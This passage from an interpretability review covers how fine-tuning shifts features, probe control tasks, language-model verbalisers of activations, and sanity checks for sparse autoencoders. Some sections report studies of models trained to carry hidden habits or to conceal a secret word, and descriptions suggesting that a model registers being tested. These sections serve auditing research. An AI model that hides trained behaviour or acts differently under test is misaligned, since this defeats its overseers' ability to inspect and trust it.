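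The synthetic images for the early layers were much the same in both networks, showing simple textures and patterns. In the deep layers of the original network, they showed complex collages of shapes resembling objects, which disappeared after fine-tuning. Graziani and colleagues attribute this to the new images, which contain repeated cell nuclei with small variations in shape and texture, so detectors for objects such as dogs or cars are of little use. They conclude that reusing ImageNet features is most meaningful in the early layers, and propose transferring only those layers.

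Their texture result further weakens the case for pre-training. They tested how well a linear regression on the activations could predict three standard measures of tissue texture. Activations from a network with random weights did only slightly worse than those from the pre-trained and fine-tuned networks, so being able to predict texture from a transferred network's activations is weak evidence that the network learned to represent texture from ImageNet.

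Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) got quite different results with faces in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*. They took an Inception-V1 network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. In the original network, the middle layers gave the most recognisable synthetic images. After fine-tuning, the top layers did, and many of their channels produced something close to a complete human face. The images from the lower layers mostly kept their patterns and changed only in colour.

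ImageNet contains many close-up photographs of animals, and fine-tuning turned several detectors for parts of animal faces into detectors for the same parts of human faces. Most of the upper channels, however, showed little resemblance to what they had been before. Features typical of CelebA appeared after fine-tuning on only 100 to 600 of its images, so old labels can't be trusted just because fine-tuning was brief.

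Szabó and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on two much smaller datasets, one with 1,360 photographs of flowers and one with 6,200 of cats and dogs. The upper channels became so repetitive that the synthetic images of two channels were often impossible to tell apart. Accuracy was still 99% for the flowers and 94% for the animals, so the repetition could not be detected from accuracy alone. Many medical datasets are about this size, and networks fine-tuned on them may also end up with many copies of a few features in their deep layers.

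Both studies rely on synthetic images, so the doubts raised by Geirhos and colleagues apply to both, but more strongly to the tissue study. Its fine-tuned network took up to 3,584 optimisation steps and a lot of manual adjustment to yield readable images, so the complex shapes may be missing partly because the method struggled to produce them. Szabó and colleagues warn that people readily make up stories about ambiguous pictures and recommend following up with measurements.

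### How far the features move

Behzadi-Khormouji, De Roeck and Oramas report such measurements in *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning* for three networks pre-trained on ImageNet: VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. They fine-tuned each on photographs of animals, on 15 kinds of scene, and on fruits and vegetables against a plain white background. After every pass through the data, they gave the same images to the original and fine-tuned networks and calculated the distance between the activations in corresponding layers, which would be zero if the activations had not changed.

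Deep layers moved much more than early layers, which moved little. The distance was already visible after the first few passes and generally kept growing. Averaged over training, it was between 0.33 and 0.58 for the animals and scenes, depending on the network, and between 0.75 and 0.92 for the fruits.

Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues conclude that how much fine-tuning changes the features depends more on the similarity between the images than on the similarity between the tasks. Fine-tuning on fruit changed the features more than fine-tuning on scenes did, even though recognising fruit, like ImageNet, involves naming objects. They also found filters that had responded to the fruit itself but, after fine-tuning, responded to the white background or the edge where it began. One such filter, in ResNet50, went from responding to the centre of an onion to responding to the area around it. A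 label like "round vegetable", though reasonable for the original filter, would have been badly misleading after fine-tuning.

The learning rate may also explain part of the difference between the datasets. It was ten times higher for the networks trained on fruit, so each training step could move their weights further. This does not affect the finding about early and deep layers, which appeared on all three datasets, but it makes the size of the gap between fruit and the other two hard to interpret.

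In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang studied a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on chest X-rays. They compared layers using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a score that is 1 if two layers arrange the same inputs in the same way and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. The table's columns run from the first layer to the last block of layers.

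| Networks compared | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and original | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned from the same weights | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Two trained from random weights | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

In the first row, similarity to the original network almost disappears by the last block. The second row compares two networks that started from identical weights and learned the same task. Their similarity in the last block was only 0.16, so labels found in one run may not apply to another.

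A high CKA score does not guarantee that the labels have survived fine-tuning, because CKA ignores rotations. A layer that had only been rotated would still score 1, even if it had lost most of its unique detectors. A low score may exaggerate the change, since Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues note that later work found CKA can be low even for simple transformations of the same features. By their own two distance measures, which do not use CKA, deep layers still change the most.

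The benefits of transfer also do not prove that the original features survived. Neyshabur and colleagues cut the new task's images into square blocks and shuffled them, reducing the block size down to single pixels. Pre-trained weights still made training faster at that size, even though no shapes or textures remained to detect. As the blocks got smaller, the accuracy advantage shrank for photographs and clip art, as expected if the network was reusing visual features, but not for simple drawings. Part of the benefit must come from something more basic, such as weights that already suit the overall statistics of pixel values.

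So far the comparisons have been between activations. Jiang, Cheng and Li (2024), in *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?*, instead asked which combinations of inputs drive the output. Take the phrase "green thumb", which means something that neither word means alone. If *v* is the model's confidence in the correct answer, the joint effect of the two words is

I = v(green, thumb) − v(green) − v(thumb) + v(neither),

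where the words missing from the brackets are masked. The same calculation extends to larger groups of words or image patches.

They calculated these effects for a linear classifier on the frozen pre-trained features and for a fine-tuned version of the same network. An effect counts as preserved to the extent that both models have it with the same sign. For example, if its strength is 0.8 in the linear classifier and 0.3 in the fine-tuned network, fine-tuning has preserved 0.3 and discarded 0.5. If the sign has flipped, fine-tuning has discarded all 0.8.

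In four image networks and two language models, fine-tuning discarded more than twice as much as it preserved. It discarded more of the complex effects, which involve many inputs, than of the simple ones, and most of what it added was also complex. These results don't cover labels on individual units, but they do show that a network with a frozen backbone and its fine-tuned version can reach their answers in largely different ways, so explaining the first is a poor substitute for explaining the second.

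In pre-training's favour, Jiang and colleagues also found that networks trained from random weights acquired only 13% to 45% of the effects that fine-tuning had preserved. Transferred networks evidently keep some useful structure that is hard to learn from a small dataset. This fits with LaViSE's higher count for the pre-trained network, although nobody has shown that the surviving structure is the part people can name.

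### Language models

People who study language models often want to fit a tool, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder, to a base model once and use it on every fine-tuned version, but fine-tuning can change the activations the tool reads. A linear probe computes *w · a + b* from the activations *a*. If fine-tuning changes the activations for some input by *d*, the probe's output changes by *w · d*. If this change is the same for every input, the probe still ranks inputs correctly and needs only a new threshold, but if it varies, the probe may no longer track the property it was trained to detect. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations using a learned dictionary of directions, has the further problem that its dictionary has no entry for a direction introduced by fine-tuning.

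Jiang and colleagues also studied BERT and a smaller related model, both fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. As in the image networks, fine-tuning discarded most of the original effects. These models are old, but results from newer ones also give reason for caution.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to have a hidden habit, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often. Then they tried to discover the habit from the models' activations on unrelated text. One of their tools, the Jacobian lens, converts activations into the words they make more likely. They fitted it to the base model and applied it to the difference between the fine-tuned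 and base models' activations.

The tools' success varied greatly with the training method, even though the models behaved alike. Habits were often harder to find when the training data was part of the model's normal preference training instead of a separate final stage, and much harder when the model learned them by imitating another model. No ranking of the training methods held for every habit, tool and base model. Szablewski and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders but got so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results.

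These models have only about a billion parameters, and the experiment tests whether tools can find a *new* behaviour, not whether a label from the base model still fits. But it shows that a tool's success on one fine-tuned model is poor evidence that it will succeed on another, even if both models share a base and behave the same way. A probe or dictionary from the base model needs to be tested again on labelled examples from each fine-tuned version.

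### Which labels to redo

The evidence supports treating layers differently according to their depth and whether their weights have changed.

| Part of the network | What to do with existing labels |
|---|---|
| Frozen layers, new images similar to the old | Check a sample on the new images |
| Frozen layers, new images very different | Relabel on the new images |
| Fine-tuned early layers | Check a sample, especially labels for colours |
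| Fine-tuned middle and deep layers | Relabel every unit that an explanation will mention |

Frozen layers need an extra check because some software keeps updating the running averages used in batch normalisation even when the weights are frozen, which changes the activations. A frozen backbone should produce identical activations for the same images before and after training, so comparing them on a few images will reveal the problem.

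Relabelling should wait until training has finished, since units can change label several times during training. It has to be repeated after any further training, and for a second run from the same starting weights. If there are too many units to relabel at once, one can pass the same set of new images through the old and new networks, correlate each unit's activations in the two networks, and start with the units that have the lowest correlations. A high correlation shows that a unit has changed little, but its old label still has to fit the new images.

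## Training a probe on frozen activations

Unlike a label, which describes one unit, a probe uses the activations of a whole layer, so it can find a property spread across hundreds of units. Probes take little compute to train and often score well, so researchers have used them to support many claims about what pre-trained networks have learned. A good score is evidence that the property can be decoded from the activations, but a flexible probe can score well by computing much of the property itself.

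### From a layer to a score

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the method to image networks. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer and a property, and collect inputs labelled for that property.
2. Run the inputs through the network without changing its weights, and record the layer's activations.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the activations from some of the inputs.
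4. Measure its accuracy on the rest.

The probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the list of activations. The softmax turns one weighted sum per class into probabilities. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*. This problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a low score is unlikely to be due to a bad starting point.

Alain and Bengio took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and trained probes to predict the ImageNet class from the raw pixels and from the output of each of 16 blocks. The error was 99% on the pixels, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every block. Each layer is computed from the one before, so the last layer can't contain any information about the class that wasn't already in the pixels. The error falls because the class becomes easier to pick out with a weighted sum. Alain and Bengio compare a picture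 of a lion with a printout of the raw bytes of an image file. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the picture.

High accuracy therefore shows that this kind of classifier can predict the property from this layer on inputs like these. It doesn't show that the network uses the property or that the property comes from pre-training. A low score from a linear probe is also limited evidence that the layer lacks information about the property, because a non-linear probe might still predict it.

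Held-out data matters because a probe for retinal folds could get every training photograph right even if somebody had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. The dog-retina backbone gives 2,048 numbers per photograph, and Okur and colleagues had 2,000 photographs. A linear classifier with 2,048 weights and a constant can fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 2,049 points, unless the points line up in special ways.

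### Control tasks

Testing a probe on held-out data does not always rule out memorisation. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. Most words in the test sentences will also have appeared in the training sentences, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech. The probe could therefore score well by identifying each word and outputting its usual tag, even if the model did not represent parts of speech at all.

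*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a control task that measures how well a probe can memorise. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag from the same set of 45 used in the real task, and keeps that tag wherever it appears. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The tag must stay the same for each word because otherwise there would be nothing to learn, and all probes would do equally badly on new sentences.

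They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early pre-trained language model, using about 40,000 training sentences.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task but differ on the control task. The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity, but dropout, the usual way to regularise a probe, lowered the larger probe's selectivity slightly, to 4.1.

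A linear probe is not always the best choice, though. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A network with two hidden layers scored 92.8% on this task, compared with 91.0% for the simplest probe, even after they tuned both for selectivity. They concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some information about sentence structure.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the words, so a probe can probably identify them more easily there. Someone who picked a layer by accuracy alone might choose the one that makes memorising easiest.

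*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the reasonable objection that the control task does not resemble language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model only memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to send the labels to somebody who already has the activations. This rewards a probe for finding the labels easily as well as accurately, and the paper reports that it avoids the tuning that selectivity requires.

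*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a third objection. It used a prompted language model as the probe, which scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is probably safest for comparing probes of the same general kind.

The control also has to include any shortcut the probe can exploit. Otherwise, high selectivity may only reflect the shortcut, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is too generous in saying that it indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a good control. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from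 early in the reasoning succeed more often, so position alone is a useful clue. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the position clue. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

For the retina model, the obvious shortcut is to recognise the clinic. To control for this, one could shuffle the fold labels among photographs from the same clinic and camera, train a second probe on the shuffled labels, and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. Shuffling this way preserves each clinic's share of folds, so the second probe's accuracy measures how well a probe can do by recognising the clinic.

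### Why a probe's weights do not show what units mean

Even when a probe works, its largest weights are not a reliable guide to which units carry the property. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They were writing about brain recordings, but the same mathematics applies to activations.

Take two units whose activations are

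x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n,

where *s* is the signal to be predicted and *n* is a disturbance. Let *s* and *n* be independent, each with variance 1. In the retina model, *s* might be the presence of a fold and *n* the colour cast of the camera, which affects both units. The best probe subtracts one from the other:

x₁ − x₂ = (s + n) − n = s.

The probe's weights are *w* = (1, −1). They are equal in magnitude, but x₂ is independent of *s*, so no probe could predict the fold from x₂ alone. The probe uses x₂ only to cancel the camera's effect on x₁. Statisticians call such a variable a *suppressor*.

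To find out which units vary with the signal, one can calculate the covariance between each unit and the probe's output, *w · x*. This equals Σ*w*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the units. Here the variance of x₁ is 1 + 1 = 2, the variance of x₂ is 1, and their covariance is 1, because *n* is all they share. So

Σw = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] (1, −1)ᵀ = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues call this result the *activation pattern*. It correctly shows the signal in x₁ and none in x₂. For a probe with several outputs, they also multiply by the inverse of the outputs' covariance matrix.

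The weights can be even more misleading than this. In another of their examples, two conditions differ only in the first channel, but the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight, with the same sign. A unit that does carry the signal can also have a small weight. Weights are proportional to the pattern if the units are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is unlikely in a layer of a trained network.

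This is also a problem for explaining a diagnosis by reading the head's weights. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a medical model that subtracts a sex-specific baseline from a measured marker. Including the patient's sex improves the diagnosis even if sex has no connection with the disease. The paper takes such cases to refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. I would draw a narrower conclusion. The weights correctly show how the output changes when one input changes, but a large weight does not imply that the input is a sign of the disease. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), popular attribution methods also give importance to such suppressors.

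Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested the correction inside image networks. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and measured how the activations changed. They then compared that change with two estimates of the concept's direction: the weights of a linear classifier, and the activation pattern, which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference between the average activations with and without it. The pattern was closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 and on all three datasets. The classifier was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, as expected, since it can use suppressors.

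The pattern has its own weakness because it depends on correlations in the data. Suppose that *s* and *n* have a correlation of 0.5 instead of zero, because most of the dogs with folds happened to visit the clinic with the older camera. The weights stay at (1, −1), but the pattern becomes (1.5, 0.5), and the unit that responds only to the camera now seems to respond to folds. The correction removes the effect of suppressors, but it can't distinguish a property from anything correlated with it in the dataset.

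### Asking a language model to describe the activations

A probe predicts a property chosen in advance. Some researchers now train a language model, often called a *verbaliser*, to describe the activations of another model, the *target*, in words. This could reveal things that nobody thought to look for. But a verbaliser is also the most expressive kind of probe, with billions of weights and a great deal of knowledge of its own. The worry that a probe works out a property itself, rather than finding it in the activations, is therefore greatest for verbalisers.

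Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the target model on about a million examples. Each example pairs a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive, with the target's activations, which they add to the copy's own at placeholder positions in the prompt. The examples include questions about instructions the target received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. The resulting *activation oracle* can also take other questions.

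*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains a verbaliser to describe activations without using questions. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a description, and a second model turns it back into an activation *ĥ*. Training the two together reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so the verbaliser is rewarded when the second model can rebuild the original from its description. Both models are first trained on summaries of the text that produced the activations. After this first stage they recover about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and after full training 60% to 80%.

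Both methods teach the verbaliser to recover the text that the target was reading, which anyone who already has the text doesn't need. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether earlier verbalisers conveyed anything else, using six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, a trained verbaliser answered 64% correctly, and so did the same language model given only the text and the question. With Ministral, the model given only the text and the question did better, with 68% against the verbaliser's 61%.

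Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. This method matched or beat the trained verbaliser on four of the six kinds of question. A verbaliser could therefore pass these tests by reconstructing the text and answering from its own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, they fine-tuned a target on biographies of invented people. The trained verbaliser got a person's country right 72% of the time when it matched what the name suggested, but only 3% of the time when they shuffled the attributes among the people. When names and attributes were both fantasy, it scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned them. They also reversed the test, teaching the fantasy facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful description would have contained none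 of these facts, but the trained verbaliser gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time. Each attribute had few possible values, so some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but they still came from the verbaliser.

In a related test with at most ten possible values per attribute, a linear probe trained on the target's activations got only 18% to 38% right, which makes the zero less decisive. Perhaps the layers used did not hold the facts in an accessible form, in which case no verbaliser could have reported them. The reversed test does not have this problem, and I find it more worrying.

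Karvonen and colleagues respond by testing cases where the answer is not in the text. They used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. On a second task, finding a hidden instruction, it scored 59% against 52%, but the prompt contained that instruction in encoded form, so a reader might have been able to decode it.

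In another test, the oracle received only the difference between a model's activations on the same prompt before and after fine-tuning, so most of the prompt's effect should cancel out. The oracle could still identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, from an innocuous prompt. This is better evidence than a high score on ordinary questions, because the oracle couldn't have found the answer by reconstructing the prompt.

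Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend their method mostly by what it has helped them find. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. They also tested whether a description was connected to the output. When Opus was writing a couplet that would naturally end in "rabbit", they edited the description to say "mouse", converted the change into activations and added it to the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This shows that the edited direction affects the output, but not where the original description came from, because a reader could also have guessed "rabbit" from the first line.

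The same doubt applies to another of their results. The descriptions mentioned being tested more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. A model given only the conversations might well show the same pattern.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. A catalogue number can identify a painting without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which descriptions from a similar system identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

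Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions can make false claims about the text. When this happens, the theme is typically right but the details are wrong, as when the description of a passage about a dynasty names a king the passage never mentions. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), such errors do not become less common with training. Oracles can also give answers too generic to check, as about half of the free-text answers were in a test cited by *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and the oracle being able to put it into words.

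One response is to make the reconstruction visible. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the source text from an activation, then gives that text to a separate, frozen model that answers questions, so a reader can at least see what the answer was based on. Zhao, He and colleagues report that this can outperform verbalisers that answer questions directly, which suggests that much of what verbalisers recover from activations in such tests is the source text.

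I think the secret-word and difference tests show that verbalisers can sometimes convey more than the input. But 21% is a low rate for a tool whose mistakes read as fluently as its successes, so for now it is best to treat a description as a hypothesis to check by other means.

### What a probing report must state

Somebody who reads that a property is decodable from a network should be able to find the following:

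- the layer, and how the researcher combined activations from different positions in the image or text;
- who labelled the property, and what score one would get by always choosing the commonest label;
- the type and size of the probe, any limits on its complexity, and the number of training examples;
- what the researcher kept from appearing in both the training and test data, such as the same dog;
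- the score on a control task, and the shortcut which that task imitates;
- for a verbaliser, the score of the same language model when it has only the text;
- activation patterns as well as weights, if the report names particular units.

The text-only comparison should try several wordings of each question, because a model may fail on one and succeed on another. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which includes a test of whether descriptions reveal an essay writer's native language, asks the model each question in 32 wordings.

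The conclusion should be no broader than the test. Another researcher can check the claim that "a linear probe on the last layer detects folds in new dogs from the same three clinics", but not the claim that "the network understands folds".

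## Splitting activations into sparse features

A probe can find only properties that somebody has already thought of and labelled. Naming single units avoids this limit, but it fails when one unit responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to avoid both problems. It learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations alone and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. People then name the directions. The method has been popular for language models since 2023, and its directions are often easy to name. But several studies since 2025 have found that simpler methods do as well or better on practical tasks, and that nameable directions appear even when much of the dictionary is random.

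### More features than units

Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap, would explain why one unit can respond to unrelated things. Imagine a layer with two units that has to represent muzzles, wheels and lettering. It could use the directions

muzzle = (1, 0), wheel = (0, 1), lettering = (0.71, 0.71).

The first unit then responds to both muzzles and lettering. The images that activate it are of two unrelated kinds, so neither "muzzle" nor "lettering" alone would be a correct label. Each of the three features still has its own direction, and someone who knew the directions could look for them.

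This arrangement works only if few features are present at once. A picture with both a muzzle and a wheel gives the activations (1, 1), but so does a picture with strong lettering, because 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) is also about (1, 1). Larger layers have room for many more features. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, has 2,304 units in the layers that people usually study. Two random directions in a space that size have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, where 1 would mean the same direction. Thousands of features can therefore overlap with little interference, as long as only a few are active for any one input.

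### From activations to latents and back

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the hidden directions, along with how strongly each is present. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version, which works like this:

1. Run many inputs through the network and record the activation vector *x* for each.
2. An *encoder* computes z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of *z* are called *latents*, and there may be 32 times as many of them as there are units.
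3. A *decoder* computes a reconstruction, x̂ = W₂z + b₂. Each column of W₂ is the direction that belongs to one latent.
4. Training adjusts both parts to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises ‖z‖₁, the sum of the latents' values, which pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the strength of this penalty.

The penalty builds in an assumption about how the network stores features. In the two-unit example, a dictionary with the correct three directions can reconstruct (1, 1) exactly using either muzzle and wheel, each at strength 1, or lettering alone at strength 1.41. The penalty is 2λ for the first and 1.41λ for the second, so the autoencoder will use lettering even if the picture shows a dog beside a car. In the extreme case where two features always occur together, no method that learns only by reconstruction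 can reliably separate them without further assumptions, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning.

The *TopK* variant replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how many latents can be active. The encoder scores every latent, keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Unlike the penalty, this does not discourage large values. Two other common designs are BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent.

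People usually judge the reconstruction by its *explained variance*, which is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always predicting the average activation.

### Naming the latents

Early results were encouraging. Korznikov and colleagues recount that the first studies found latents in small language models that responded to DNA sequences or legal terminology, and that other researchers soon trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists some practical successes, such as removing a bias from a classifier and stopping a model from writing regular expressions, but notes that each of these studies examined a single example and that their baselines varied in quality.

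100,000 latents are too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models. In a typical procedure, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 pieces of text that activated each latent most, and GPT-4o-mini used them to write a short description of the latent. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini was then given the description and 100 new pieces of text, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones did. The latent's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, and guessing would give 0.5.

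Like some of the scores that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, this score barely penalises a description that is too broad, because random text rarely contains anything close to the latent's subject. A latent can also score well but fail to respond to much of what its description covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write new texts similar to the examples that activated each latent, then checked whether the latent responded. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures, since human judges called 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

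One known cause is *absorption*. Once a dictionary has a latent for algebra, the pressure to use few latents can switch off the more general mathematics latent whenever algebra appears. The label "mathematics" then fits every text that activates the general latent, but a reader can't tell from it that the latent stays off for algebra.

### Testing dictionaries against random ones

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, which matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

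When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3), although they explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs failed for another reason. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

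In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. The features they found were almost all among the most common. A dictionary may therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features, especially the rare ones.

The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real network. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

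For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three that they had handicapped:

- The *Frozen Decoder* gives every latent a random direction that never changes, so training can adjust only when each latent responds.
- The *Frozen Encoder* fixes random weights for detecting each latent, so training can adjust only its threshold and its direction.
- The *Soft-Frozen Decoder* lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

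The third came from an observation about ordinary training. One dictionary explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the training steps and 86% at the end. At the 5% point, most of its directions had hardly moved from where they started.

They tested all of these on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents. The probing test trains a classifier on the single latent that best separates two classes of text. For causal editing, they replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents.

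| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best handicapped dictionary scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests does not show that a dictionary has found meaningful features. They suspect that a dictionary can do well at probing through size alone, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

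Their summary uses the best score from any handicapped dictionary on each measure (0.87, 0.69 and 0.73), which makes the gap look smaller than it is for any single dictionary. The Frozen Decoder did nearly as well as the trained dictionary on probing but much worse on editing, and only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. The Soft-Frozen Decoder did best overall, but it is less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and 0.6 is far above the 0.02 typical of unrelated directions. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers that maximum to about 0.31. Editing then fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64, so the decoder kept much of its performance even under the tighter limit.

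Over three layers in two language models, the fully trained dictionaries were also significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, and the interpretability scores came from one run and 200 latents per dictionary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites another causal test, on how a model works out whom a sentence refers to. In that test, a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues present their study as a criticism of current tests rather than a verdict on the method.

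The interpretability result is the problem for the claim about pre-training. If directions held close to random values get almost the same score as learned ones, a list of well-named latents is weak evidence that pre-training gave the network interpretable features. Other researchers have found interpretable latents in language models with random weights. There is less evidence about image networks. Korznikov and colleagues compared latents from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, with latents from entirely random dictionaries. Some trained latents showed clearer concepts in two of the four layers, but many remained ambiguous in the other two.

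### Comparisons with simpler methods

If latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on a few of them should need less data than one trained on all the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had made the front page. For each task, they chose up to 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with five kinds of probe on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B.

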